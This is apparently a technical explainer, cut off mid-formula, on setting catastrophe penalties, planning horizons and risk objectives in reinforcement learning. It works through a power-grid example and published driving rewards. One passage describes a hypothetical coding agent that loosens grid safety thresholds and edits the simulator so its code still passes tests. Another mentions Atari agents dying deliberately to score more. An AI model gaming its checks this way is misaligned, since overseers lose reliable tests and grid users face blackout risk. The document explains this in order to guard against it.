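# Reward functions and planning horizons for learned policies that face rare catastrophes

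## The decision problem, and why rare catastrophes are hard to learn from

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. It tries an action, receives a numerical score for the result, and over many tries moves towards the behaviour with the higher average score. Engineers have applied it to robot control, energy storage and driving, among other things. Because the method relies on averages, it has trouble with rare disasters. A power grid, for example, can run for decades without a general blackout. The records of those decades contain almost nothing about blackouts, so they give a program little basis for learning to guard against one.

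### Agents, policies and returns

The agent is the learning program, and the environment is whatever it acts on. At each step the agent observes a state, a description of the current situation, and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a number the designers defined beforehand. The policy is the rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does, and training changes that rule. An episode is one run of the policy from a starting state to an end, and the return is the sum of the rewards along the way.

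Designers usually let later rewards count for less. They pick a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, and multiply each reward by γ once for every step of delay, so that the return becomes

$$r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

With γ = 0.99, the weights in this sum add up to 1/(1 − γ) = 100. This total is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps ahead that the agent takes into account.

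The expected return from a state, if the agent follows a given policy from there on, is the value of that state. The agent does not know it and has to estimate it. The plainest way is to average the returns of many episodes. Temporal-difference learning, a method in wide use, corrects the estimate V after every single step instead:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,]$$

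Here s is the old state, s′ is the new state, r is the reward for the transition between them, and α is a small step size. Both methods replace a true expectation with a sample, which is only reliable if events appear in it about as often as they occur in reality.

A simulator is a program that stands in for the real system during training or testing. A simulated blackout hurts nobody, and the people who build the simulator can choose the weather conditions it simulates.

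### A grid controller with two choices

For example, a controller might set a power grid's reserves, the generating capacity kept ready beyond expected demand. Each day it chooses lean or full reserves before it knows the weather. Lean reserves save 1 unit of money a day compared with full ones. One day in 100 is stormy, and on a stormy day with lean reserves the chance of a blackout is 1%. The chance of a blackout on any given day is therefore 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000, with lean reserves and zero with full ones. A blackout costs 50,000 units.

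If a day with full reserves counts as 0, the expected reward of a lean day is

$$1 - 0.0001 \times 50{,}000 = -4$$

Lean reserves save 1 unit a day but lose 5 a day on average, so the controller should never choose them. This is easy to calculate from the averages, but the agent has only its daily experience to learn from, and on nearly all days lean reserves earn 1 unit and nothing goes wrong.

The example is deliberately simple. The agent starts each day in the same state, and its choice has consequences only that day, so the discount factor doesn't affect which option is better. The agent only has to estimate the daily risk from experience. Lean reserves would be the right choice if that risk were below 1 in 50,000, but it is 1 in 10,000.

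### What counts as a catastrophe

From here on, "catastrophe" means an outcome that is rare under ordinary operation, far more harmful than ordinary errors, and often irreversible. An outcome can have one of these properties without the others. For example, a meter misreading that happens once in ten years is rare but harmless, and breaking a vase is irreversible but does little harm. If an outcome is severe but common, the agent sees plenty of examples, and ordinary training will usually teach the agent to avoid it.

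Published definitions tend to use one or two of the properties. *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events* (Frank, Mannor and Precup, 2008) combines probability with effect. It defines a rare event as one that the environment produces with a small probability, whatever the agent does, and that substantially changes the value of at least one state under the policy in question. By this definition, the storm is a rare event for a controller that keeps low reserves, but not for one that always keeps full reserves.

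Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *A Black Swan Hypothesis*, likewise start from events that are statistically rare and carry extremely high risk. They add that such events can arise even in an unchanging environment, because people can misjudge an event's value or likelihood. They are describing human misperception, but the grid agent is in much the same position. It can get the likelihood badly wrong even though the weather statistics never shift.

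### Rarity: too few examples to average

An agent that runs lean reserves for 10,000 days, about 27 years, should expect one blackout on average. The chance that it meets none is 0.9999^10,000, or 37%. The agent then averages the rewards it has received.

| Blackouts in 10,000 lean days | Probability | Average reward per lean day | Choice the average supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | +1 | lean |
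| 1 | 37% | −4 | full |
| 2 | 18% | −9 | full |
| 3 or more | 8% | −14 or lower | full |

In more than a third of cases, then, an agent with 27 years of experience wrongly concludes that lean reserves are better. Its arithmetic is correct, but its data contain no evidence against that conclusion. A shorter trial is more misleading. After 1,000 days with lean reserves, the chance of having seen no catastrophe is still 90%, so the agent is very likely to reach the wrong conclusion.

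Trained agents have the same problem. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, trained a simulated humanoid to stand without falling. After 300,000 training episodes, the agent still fell about once in 110,000 episodes, a rate that ordinary testing would miss. When they compared 50 versions of the agent by random testing, 36 never failed, so the test gave no basis for choosing among those 36. A learner that picks its policy by average return likewise cannot rank policies whose differences have not yet affected the returns it has seen.

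*The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction* attributes the difficulty to the long timescale of such events and to the need for relative accuracy in very small values. If the true daily blackout risk is 1 in 10,000, an estimate of 1 in 100,000 is off by only 0.00009 in absolute terms, but it is too low by a factor of ten and reverses the decision.

Giving more weight to the worst outcomes and less to the average does not solve this problem, because changing the objective adds no data. The usual measure of the worst outcomes is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss within the worst share of outcomes, such as the worst 1%. If an agent's records contain no blackout, that worst 1% contains only ordinary days. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (Pérez Mendoza and Godin, 2026) points out that only a small fraction of training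 observations give direct information about the extreme tail, and that the fraction shrinks as the tail gets more extreme. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that a tail objective depends most on small probabilities, which a learner estimates least reliably.

Rarity can also undo learning that has already happened, because neural networks may forget disasters that they no longer meet.

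### Severity: small errors in probability, large errors in value

The reward of a lean day is +1 on 9,999 days out of 10,000 and −49,999 on the remaining one, which gives a mean of −4 and a standard deviation of about 500 units. The typical error of an average over n days is 500/√n, so after 10,000 days it is 5 units, more than the difference between lean and full reserves. To bring the error down to 1 unit, the agent would need 250,000 lean days, or nearly seven centuries. A sample average settles quickly when rewards stay within a narrow range, but a rare, enormous loss makes it settle slowly, and a larger loss makes it settle more slowly still.

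The more severe the catastrophe, the smaller the probability that the agent must also be able to distinguish from zero. In the grid, the break-even risk is 1 in 50,000 a day. Uesato and colleagues describe a car company that decides one accident through the car's own fault outweighs 100 million miles of faultless driving. The break-even risk is then 1 in 100 million per mile, and at any higher risk the company should not drive the car.

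How bad does an outcome have to be before the word catastrophe fits? "Worse than the best possible" is too weak a standard, since a merely mediocre controller meets it. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, propose a scale between two reference values. Baseline value, V∅, is what people get if nobody deploys the agent at all. Orthogonal value, V⊥, is the value of a course of events that has nothing to do with what people want; technically, it is independent of their reward function and has the simplest possible description. Performance V is catastrophic to degree η, a number between 0 and 1, if

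$$V \le \eta V^{\perp} + (1-\eta)V^{\emptyset}$$

At η = 0 the agent does no better than the baseline, which is the value reached without it, and at η = 1 it has undone everything that made the starting situation good. In the paper's example, a robot that knocks over a vase ends up only slightly below the baseline. In a small worked model, people on a 48-by-48 grid of squares gradually move towards a state they like. The baseline there is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so an agent that achieves 3.9 is catastrophic to degree η = 0.5.

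The scale gives severity a zero point and a unit, which a bare figure such as 50,000 lacks. However, Marklund and colleagues grade expected performance, averaged over everything that might happen. If the operators kept full reserves before the agent arrived, permanently lean reserves fall short of that baseline by an average of 4 units a day. That is detrimental, but it is slight compared with the value of a working grid, so the average again hides the blackout. For policies that do well on almost every day, it makes more sense to apply the word "catastrophic" to the outcome and to ask separately how probable that outcome is.

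### Irreversibility: no second try

Learning by trial and error works only if the learner can carry on after an error. Suppose a controller runs with low reserves until its first blackout and keeps full reserves from then on. On average, it saves 10,000 units over 10,000 days before a blackout that costs 50,000. It ends up with the correct policy, but is 40,000 units worse off than a controller that kept full reserves from the start. A rich utility could accept that loss as the cost of learning. If the blackout bankrupts the utility or kills people, the controller learns the correct policy too late for it to help.

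The simple version of the example has no lasting damage, because each morning starts afresh, so any permanent harm has to be counted in the 50,000. Richer problems have states the agent cannot recover from, and the timing of the warning then matters. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, distinguish catastrophe states, which a good policy would rarely or never visit, from danger states, which lie a small number of steps before them. They trained a second network to predict imminent catastrophe and subtracted its prediction from the agent's reward. The penalty helped when it started early enough for the agent to change course. When it covered only the last few steps, it seemed not to help, because the catastrophe was already inevitable. A reward that includes no penalty until the lights go out also warns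 the agent too late if the decisive mistake came a week earlier.

### Sampling the storm more often than it comes

There is a standard remedy for rarity alone. Draw the rare cases more often than they occur, and count each of them for correspondingly less. Statisticians call this importance sampling. If p(x) is the true probability of a case x, q(x) the probability with which the simulator produces it, and f(x) the quantity of interest, then

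$$\mathbb{E}_{p}[f(x)] = \sum_x p(x) f(x) = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,f(x) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,f(x)\right]$$

Weighting each simulated case by p/q, where p is its true probability and q is its probability in the simulator, gives an unbiased estimate of the average under the true probabilities. This holds for any choice of q, as long as the simulator can produce every case that contributes to that average.

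Suppose the grid simulator makes every second day stormy. Following Frank and colleagues, each day is weighted by the true probability of its weather divided by the simulated probability, which gives 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 for a stormy day and 0.99/0.5 = 1.98 for a fair one. Lean reserves now produce a blackout on one simulated day in 200, so 10,000 lean days bring about 50 blackouts, and a record with none is practically impossible. Each blackout counts for 0.02 × 50,000 = 1,000 units, so the estimated loss averages 1,000/200 = 5 units a day, which is correct. The typical error of this estimate after 10,000 days falls from 5 units to about 0.7, so reaching the same precision takes one fiftieth as many days.

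The simulator's builders alter only the weather. A given storm still has the original 1% chance of bringing down a lean grid. Frank and colleagues likewise assume that they can adjust only the rate of the rare event.

The identity is exact, but the estimate will be wrong if the designers use the wrong storm rate. If the true rate is 2% and they believe it is 1%, every storm gets half the weight it should, and the estimated loss is 5 units instead of 10. Weighting also can't correct a simulator that misrepresents what a storm does to the lines. A badly chosen q can make the estimate less reliable. If the simulator produced storms on one day in 1,000, each would carry a weight of 10, and a single blackout would enter the average as a loss of 500,000.

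*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) notes that importance sampling induces many failures by design, which may be dangerous if they are severe. Failures such as blackouts are therefore better induced in simulation, where fifty of them are easy to produce and harm no one.

### What the designer has to decide

The designer of the controller makes several choices, and the early ones constrain the later ones. The first is the penalty for a blackout. At 50,000 units, full reserves are the better policy, and below 10,000 lean reserves are better by the same calculation, so this number determines the policy before training starts. The designer then chooses whether to optimise the average outcome, the average subject to a limit on blackout risk, or the tail of the losses. The next choice is the planning horizon. If lean operation wears out equipment that fails years later, a short horizon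 leaves that damage out of the calculation, however large the penalty for it.

The written reward may not match what the designer wants. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, imagine a highly capable coding agent that maintains an energy grid's software and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them and changes the simulator so that its code still passes. This reduces the number of outages but raises the risk of a major blackout. The lean-reserves agent failed because it had too little data, even though its reward was correct. This agent fails because it is skilled enough to exploit an incorrect reward, so more experience would not fix the problem. The designer therefore has to test the reward before trusting anything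 trained on it.

Building a simulator is worthwhile only after that. The simulator must include the storms and model their effects correctly, and training must include enough blackouts for the agent to learn from. When the controller moves to the real grid, the designer must decide how much it may still experiment, since each lean day there carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of a real blackout. Before the operators hand over the reserves permanently, someone must estimate how often the finished policy will fail, which takes far more trials than a clean test record suggests.

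## Setting the cost of a catastrophe in the reward

When designers choose the penalty for a catastrophe, they also set the rate of catastrophes that the agent will tolerate, often without meaning to. For example, if an agent gains 1 unit of reward each day it takes a risk and loses P units when the catastrophe happens, it breaks even at one catastrophe per P days of risk-taking.

In the grid, the break-even penalty is 10,000. A penalty of 1,000 is too small, even though it is 1,000 times the daily gain, because a lean day still has an expected reward of 1 − 0.0001 × 1,000 = +0.9. An agent trained with that penalty would learn to keep lean reserves, which is the wrong policy, even with unlimited data.

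Only the ratio of the penalty to the gain matters, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged. If fuel prices rise so that lean reserves save 3 units a day, the break-even penalty rises to 30,000. *Advanced Longitudinal Control and Collision Avoidance for High-Risk Edge Cases* (2025) gives −3,000 as an example of the large negative number usually assigned to a collision, but whether it is large depends on how much reward the car earns per step and for how many steps.

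### The crash rates that published driving rewards tolerate

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) calculated this exchange rate for published reward functions. They reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten of them closely. Only one of the ten fully described its problem, so they got the missing details of the other nine by writing to the researchers. They could calculate the exchange rate for every reward except one, from a task in which collisions appeared to be impossible.

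For each reward function, they estimated the undiscounted return of three drives: one where the car drives faultlessly until it crashes halfway to its destination, one where it stays parked, and one where it arrives. People would rank arrival first and the crash last, but seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher return than staying parked. One of those seven came from a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. Without it, the count is six of eight.

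Under the reward published with CARLA, an open driving simulator, a car that crashes can score higher than one that stays parked. The reward gives 1 unit per metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 for total collision damage. A car that crashes halfway along a 1 km route gets 500 units for distance and 3 for gaining speed, and loses 2 for leaving its lane. Its total is 501, compared with 0 for the parked car.

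A reward can also rank the three drives correctly and still tolerate far too many crashes. Knox, in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, a lecture, assigns 10 to arrival, 0 to parking and −50 to a crash. A car that crashes on one trip in ten then averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so driving beats parking, though hardly anyone would get into that car. To catch this, Knox and colleagues looked for the indifference point. This is the probability p of arriving at which driving and parking have the same expected return G:

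$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{arrival}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

Rearranging gives the number of successful trips per crash at which the two tie:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{G_{\text{parked}} - G_{\text{crash}}}{G_{\text{arrival}} - G_{\text{parked}}}$$

The numerator is the loss from a crash compared with staying parked, and the denominator is the gain from a successful trip. In the grid, full reserves correspond to parking. The formula gives 49,999 quiet lean days per blackout, which is the same break-even risk of 1 in 50,000.

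One of the nine rewards, by Isele and colleagues, was for crossing an intersection. It gave −10 for a collision, +1 for getting across and −0.01 for each 0.2-second step. A successful crossing takes about 4 seconds, or 20 steps, and returns 0.8. A crash halfway across returns −10.1, and sitting still until the 20-second limit returns −1. Compared with sitting still, a successful crossing gains 1.8 and a crash loses 9.1. Driving and sitting still therefore have the same expected return at about five successful crossings per crash, or a success probability of 0.83. Each crossing is about 20 metres long, so this is one crash per 0.11 km, including the half-crossing before the collision.

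The table compares this reward and CARLA's with the rewards used in LeTS-Drive (a system for driving through crowds), a roundabout task by Chen and colleagues, and a town-driving task by Wang and colleagues.

| Reward function | Crash halfway | Parked | Arrival | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isele and colleagues | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 | tie at one crash per 0.11 km |
| LeTS-Drive | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 | tie at one crash per 1.02 km |
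| CARLA | 501 | 0 | 1,003 | crash beats parking |
| Chen and colleagues | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 | crash beats parking |
| Wang and colleagues | 174.8 | −3,711 | 549.6 | crash beats parking |

(For LeTS-Drive, the appendix by Knox and colleagues prints a crash return of −515.71, which leaves out the term for speed. Their published result needs the −2,342 given here.)

For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how far people drive per police-reported crash. Their most dangerous category was drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17, whose risk they put at 37 times that of the age group. Such a driver crashes roughly once every 2,000 km. None of the nine rewards requires safer driving than that. LeTS-Drive's, the strictest, would still favour driving over parking for a car that crashes 2,000 times as often. For the intersection reward to meet even the drunk teenager's standard, the tie would have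 to come at one crash per 100,000 crossings, which would take a collision penalty of about 180,000 instead of 10.

These estimates depend on assumed speeds and route lengths, and on faultless driving until the crash. Different assumptions would change the numbers, but hardly by the factor of thousands that separates them from human driving. The estimates describe only the reward, and a designer can reduce crashes by other means, such as a separate limit on the failure probability.

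More recent driving rewards have similar ratios. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), reaching the goal adds 1, a collision subtracts 0.75, and the episode continues after a collision. An agent that hits another car and then reaches its goal scores 0.25, more than one that never moves. That may matter less for agents in a simulator than for a real car. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives 100 for arrival and −50 for a collision. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 for arrival, −10 for hitting a vehicle and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. If parking scored 0 and these were the only terms, driving would score the same as parking at one arrival per two collisions under the first of these two rewards, and at three arrivals per five struck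 pedestrians or cyclists under the second. Both rewards have other terms, such as progress or smoothness, so these ratios are rough.

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask et al., 2026) makes the agent's tolerance for collisions adjustable. Each waypoint adds 0.25 to the reward, and a collision with another vehicle at v metres per second subtracts C(1 + 0.1v). Sisask et al. draw C at random between 0 and 1 and give it to the agent as an input, because they want a varied population of simulated drivers, including some reckless ones. In a collision at 10 metres per second, an agent with C = 1 loses as much as it earns from eight waypoints, while an agent with C = 0.1 loses less than it earns from one.

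### Eight checks on a reward function

Knox and colleagues propose eight checks, including ranking the drives and finding the indifference point. The table lists all eight, with an invented example of the grid controller failing each one.

| Flaw to look for | How it might appear in the grid |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping: rewards for behaviour that seems helpful, beside those for outcomes | a bonus for every generator that is running, needed or not |
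| A ranking that contradicts human consensus | a year with a blackout scores above a quiet year with full reserves |
| The wrong risk tolerance | the penalty is 1,000, so one blackout in 1,000 days breaks even |
| A loophole that the agent can learn | the agent cuts off districts one by one, because only a general blackout costs anything |
| A missing attribute | wear on the equipment costs nothing |
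| A redundant attribute | the blackout penalty and a separate repair bill both include the broken lines |
| Trial-and-error design | the designer lowers the penalty until the agent starts to use lean reserves |
| An incomplete description of the problem | nobody has written down whether a blackout ends the episode |

If any of the first four fails, the reward has a fault. The last four are warnings that call for a closer look.

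Thirteen of the 19 papers used shaping to reward or punish some driving habit, such as keeping to the middle of the lane. One of them penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving erratically. Eight of the ten papers under close study used shaping, and none of the eight separated it from the true reward. Certain methods of shaping provably leave the best policy unchanged, but none of the eight discussed such a guarantee.

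Trial and error was just as common. All eight research groups that described their design process had adjusted the reward until the agent behaved acceptably. Knox reports a later survey in which 92% of 24 experienced practitioners had designed their latest reward this way. A reward tuned to one algorithm and one length of training may fail with others. Rare catastrophes add another difficulty, because a penalty of 1,000 and one of 50,000 produce the same rewards in a trial without a blackout. The designer can't learn from such a trial how large the penalty should be.

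### A penalty larger than anything the agent can gain

A learned policy may cause a catastrophe on purpose if doing so increases its total reward. In the Atari game Road Runner, learning agents have discovered that dying at a precise moment sends them back to repeat part of the first level, where they score more than on the harder second level. A small penalty for dying would not stop them, because the extra points would outweigh it.

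In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) treated some outcomes in Atari games as catastrophes, including any death on Road Runner's first level. In their main scheme a human blocks dangerous actions, while in a comparison scheme the agent only receives a penalty. They set this penalty in Pong and Road Runner above the largest total discounted reward of an episode, so that no later reward could make up for a catastrophe. They took that maximum from the best scores agents had reached without oversight, and made the penalty larger than it by 46 in Pong and by 15,000 in Road Runner.

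The penalty removed the incentive to cause catastrophes but did not stop them. They became much rarer than with no oversight, but their rate did not appear to be falling to zero. In Pong, the main cause seems to have been forgetting, which a larger penalty does not fix.

A penalty that satisfies the rule can also be too small to deter low-probability risks. With a discount factor of 0.99, the grid agent can collect at most 100 units of discounted reward from lean days, so a penalty of 101 satisfies the rule. A lean day is then worth 1 − 0.0001 × 101, or about +0.99, so the agent always runs lean. The penalty must exceed both everything the agent could still gain after a catastrophe and the gain from the risk divided by the highest tolerable probability of catastrophe.

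Saunders and colleagues could not apply the rule in Space Invaders, where the catastrophe was shooting one's own defensive barriers, because their version of DQN clips every reward to either +1 or −1. DQN is an algorithm that trains a neural network to predict returns, and clipping keeps the numbers in a range that the network handles well. But clipping also makes the penalty for a catastrophe no larger than the reward for one ordinary success, so two later successes can outweigh it. In the grid, clipping would turn the blackout's −49,999 into −1, and the expected reward of a lean day would be 0.9999 − 0.0001 = +0.9998. An inspector who read only the written reward would miss the problem, because it would still include the 50,000 penalty.

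Dividing all rewards by a constant avoids the problem because it preserves their ratios. Saunders and colleagues divided Road Runner's rewards by 100. But if the grid's designer divides by 50,000 to bring the blackout penalty down to 1, the daily saving shrinks to 0.00002, which may be too small for the network to learn from. Saunders and colleagues mention a modified DQN that learns values of very different sizes, and warn that deep reinforcement learning will not always handle extreme outliers easily.

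### When a crash ends the costs

Many designers penalize each step slightly so that the agent finishes quickly. If a crash ends the episode, the agent avoids the remaining step penalties by crashing. Suppose the penalty is 1 per step and 500 for a crash, and 1,000 steps remain. An agent that continues to the time limit gets −1,000, and one that crashes immediately gets −500. Crashing therefore earns the higher return, although the designer meant the crash penalty as a deterrent.

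The error is hard to notice while the agent is competent. If it can reach its goal in 200 steps, it loses only 200 in step penalties and has no reason to crash. It does have a reason when it gets stuck, or early in training, when it can't yet reach the goal. Discounting at γ = 0.99 removes that reason by reducing the total penalty for the remaining 1,000 steps to about 100. An engineer who later raises γ to make the agent more far-sighted could therefore bring back the incentive to crash, even with the same crash penalty.

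Under the roundabout reward of Chen and colleagues, a stationary car loses 1 unit a second, or 50 over the full time limit. The penalty for a crash is 10, plus 1 for leaving the lane, so a car that is stuck with more than 11 seconds left scores higher by crashing. Under the reward of Wang and colleagues, given the assumptions Knox and colleagues made, a stationary car loses about 10 units a second and the penalty for a crash is 50, so standing still for about five seconds is as bad as a collision.

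The same thing can happen in the grid even when the penalty is right. Suppose the reward includes the whole cost of running the system, 20 units a day with full reserves and 19 with lean ones, and a blackout costs 50,000 units and ends the episode. A blackout then also eliminates the running costs for all remaining days. With more than 2,000 days left, those costs exceed 40,000 units, and the chance of avoiding them, together with the 1 unit saved each day by running lean, outweighs the added risk of the penalty. The agent runs lean until about 2,000 days remain, then switches to full reserves.

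Adding a constant to every reward can remove the incentive to crash, but it can also remove the incentive to reach the goal. If the designer adds 2 to a step reward of −1, the agent receives 1 per step for as long as the episode lasts, so it may drive in circles instead of finishing. As Knox explains, a constant is harmless only if all possible episodes from a given state have the same length. A better repair is to subtract the remaining step penalties at the moment of the crash, in addition to the crash penalty. In the grid, this restores the correct difference of 4 units a day between lean and full reserves.

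Ending the episode after a catastrophe adds to the deterrent when the later rewards are positive. Sisask et al. end an agent's run after a vehicle collision if the agent's coefficient C is at least 0.5, so a cautious agent that collides receives the penalty and also loses the rewards for all its later waypoints.

### What a very large penalty does to learning

Too small a penalty is dangerous, but one reason not to choose an enormous one is that it doesn't make the catastrophe easier to learn about. On lean days the standard deviation of the reward is about P/100, and the difference in average reward between lean and full reserves is always less than P/10,000. Both grow with P, but their ratio never falls below 100. However large the penalty, the agent needs at least 100², or 10,000, lean days before the typical error of an average shrinks to the size of the difference.

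A larger penalty also makes each blackout distort the agent's estimates more. Suppose an agent estimates the value of a lean day at +1 and corrects that estimate by 1% of the error each day. One blackout with a penalty of 50,000 lowers the estimate to −499, although the true value at that penalty is −4. If the agent keeps running lean in order to learn, each quiet day moves the estimate back towards +1. It is positive again after 619 days, long before the next blackout is due. With a penalty of 500,000, this would take 848 days. With either penalty, the estimate is almost never close to the true value. A smaller daily correction would make the estimate steadier but slow the agent's learning.

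If the agent acts on its estimate instead, it gives up lean reserves after the first blackout and never collects the experience that would correct the figure of −499. Keeping full reserves happens to be the right policy here. But if the true risk were one in a million, a single blackout would still make the agent keep full reserves forever, without good reason.

Driving agents can get stuck in a similar way, even when what they have learned is correct. Knox and colleagues consider the objection that a realistic collision penalty would teach an unskilled agent that it drives too badly to drive at all, so it would stay parked and never improve. With the intersection reward, a beginner that crashes once per ten successful crossings should drive only if the collision penalty is below about 19. It would stay parked under a penalty of 180,000, which is what it would take to require it to drive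 at least as safely as a drunk teenager.

They propose setting the true collision penalty first and using milder penalties only temporarily. The designer starts training with a low collision weight and raises it to the true value as the driving improves. After that, the earlier leniency no longer affects which policy is best. They also suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well. They report no experiments for either suggestion, and the schedule needs care because an agent that faces the full penalty too early can still learn to stay in the parking space.

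Another approach is to penalise danger before it becomes a collision. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) keeps a penalty for collisions and adds graded penalties based on the car's clearance from other vehicles and obstacles, taking their movement into account. The agent has more to learn from because near misses are far more common than crashes. However, this is reward shaping, and a car rewarded for keeping its distance may avoid a tight manoeuvre that it ought to make. Knox recommends keeping such terms in a separate function and plotting the true return beside the shaped one to reveal any growing gap.

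### Harms that have no market price

The 50,000 units in the grid example are given. A real designer has to add up lost production, spoiled goods, repairs, injuries and deaths, and only some of these have a price. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every part of the reward in money, so that the parts can be added without arbitrary weights. The designer can estimate what people would pay to get or avoid outcomes that have no market price.

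Government agencies already use such a figure for deaths, called the value of a statistical life. It is a price for reducing small risks of death, and the US Department of Transportation set it at $11.6 million for 2020. If 100,000 people would each pay $116 to lower their own risk of dying by 1 in 100,000, they would together pay $11.6 million to prevent one expected death. If 1 unit of reward in the grid example stands for $10,000, a blackout that causes $384 million of economic damage and ten deaths costs $500 million ($384 million plus $116 million), or 50,000 units. Leaving out the deaths would reduce the penalty to 38,400 units.

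The method has gaps. The value of a statistical life concerns small risks spread over many people, and it may not scale up to a disaster that destroys a city. Other harms are hard to convert into money at all. Knox and colleagues discuss breaches of traffic law, which may lead to fines, lost time or prison, and also impose costs on police and courts. The total also depends on whose losses count, and passengers, manufacturers and pedestrians would disagree about that.

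A designer who can't put a number on the harm can start from a tolerable rate. If the regulator accepts one blackout in 100 years (36,500 days) and lean reserves save 1 unit a day, the matching penalty is 36,500 units. This method doesn't require valuing a life, but it makes the penalty depend on the saving. If the saving rises to 3 units a day, the penalty must rise to 109,500 to keep the same standard, whereas a penalty based on damage would not change. The penalty sets the level of risk at which the agent stops running lean reserves, but it doesn't guarantee any particular rate of blackouts, because the agent still weighs gains against losses.

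### When the designer misjudges the catastrophe

Both ways of setting a penalty rely on human judgement of rare events, which Lee and colleagues warn can be wrong. They formally define an action in a given state as an "S-black swan" (S for stationary, meaning that the environment does not change) if it occurs with a small positive probability but people treat it as impossible, and if people also underestimate its loss by more than some large fixed amount.

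The definition builds on cumulative prospect theory, a psychological model of how people distort gains, losses and probabilities. In the paper's insurance example, most people facing a 1% risk of losing 1,000 will pay a premium of 15, although the expected loss is only 10. They give a rare loss too much weight, whereas an S-black swan requires them to give it none, so the theory doesn't predict whether a particular designer will give a rare loss too much weight or too little. The paper's example of a real catastrophe is the bankruptcy of Lehman Brothers in 2008. It argues that only investors' perception of the bank changed in the last 72 hours. That is one interpretation of a much-disputed event, and it isn't evidence about people who write reward functions.

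According to the mathematical results, such a distortion, if it exists, does not change the best action when it preserves the order of the rewards, each action has one fixed reward, and the decision takes a single step. With three states and two steps, misjudged probabilities alone can change the best action. This can also happen with the grid, because the weather affects the outcome after the reserves are chosen. For example, a designer who believes a blackout is impossible will choose lean reserves.

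In another theorem, the agent's estimates converge, as it gathers more experience, to the values of the world as people perceive it. Under the theorem's conditions, the gap between those values and the true ones stays above a fixed minimum, however long the agent learns. The minimum grows with the distortion of the reward and with the probability of the misjudged events. In the grid, a designer who believes that the loss from a blackout is 5,000 units instead of 50,000 gets an agent that values a lean day at 1 − 0.5 = +0.5, when the true value is −4. A thousand more years of records would not close this gap of 4.5, because every blackout in them would be recorded with the wrong loss.

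Lee and colleagues conclude that people must correct their perceptions, and more often where the distortion is larger, but offer no procedure for doing so. The indifference calculation can serve as a modest one. It shows that a penalty of 5,000 treats one blackout every 14 years as acceptable in exchange for lean reserves, even though the number itself may look reasonable. People who depend on the grid can object to that trade-off without knowing anything about reward functions.

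## Choosing between the average, a constraint and the tail

After putting a price on a blackout, the designer still has to choose what the agent should optimise. At 50,000 units per blackout, the choice hardly matters, because full reserves are both safer and cheaper on average. But if a blackout really costs only 5,000 units, a lean day saves 1 unit and loses an average of 0.5 to blackouts, and the usual objectives lead to different policies.

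### Four objectives for one grid

Let π be the policy and R its return over an episode, here a year of 365 days. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi[R]$$

Keeping lean reserves all year has an expected return of 365 × 0.5 = 182.5 units, compared with 0 for keeping full reserves. Lean is the better policy on average, even though 3.6% of lean years contain a blackout.

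Operators who find 3.6% too high can keep the average as their objective and add a limit. Let C be the number of blackouts in the year, or any other cost they want to restrict, and d the most they will accept:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[C] \le d$$

This is a constrained Markov decision process (MDP), which adds a limit to the standard mathematical form of such problems. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) calls it the prevalent formalism in safe reinforcement learning. The limit can also apply to the probability of a failure, which for events as rare as blackouts nearly equals the expected number of failures. A yearly limit of 0.1% lets the controller run lean on 10 days, for an average gain of 5 units. The operators forgo the other 177.5 units they could gain on average without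 the limit.

A third objective looks only at the worst years. Let X be the year's loss, which is negative if the controller saves money, and let the quantile q_α be the level that X stays at or below with probability α. CVaR averages the quantiles beyond α:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\int_\alpha^1 q_\beta \, d\beta$$

At α = 95% this is the average loss in the worst 5% of years. The 95% quantile on its own is useless here. Since 96.4% of lean years pass without a blackout, it equals −365, a saving, and it would still be −365 if a blackout cost a billion units. CVaR does include the blackouts, because every blackout year falls within the worst 5%. A lean year has 0.0365 blackouts on average, so

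$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{95\%} = \frac{0.0365 \times 5{,}000}{0.05} - 365 = 3{,}285$$

Full reserves have a CVaR of 0, so by this measure they are better.

The fourth objective is for designers who don't trust their model of the grid. Suppose engineers can establish only that a storm brings down a lean grid with a probability between 1% and 3%. The designer can then choose the policy that does best under the least favourable model m in the set M:

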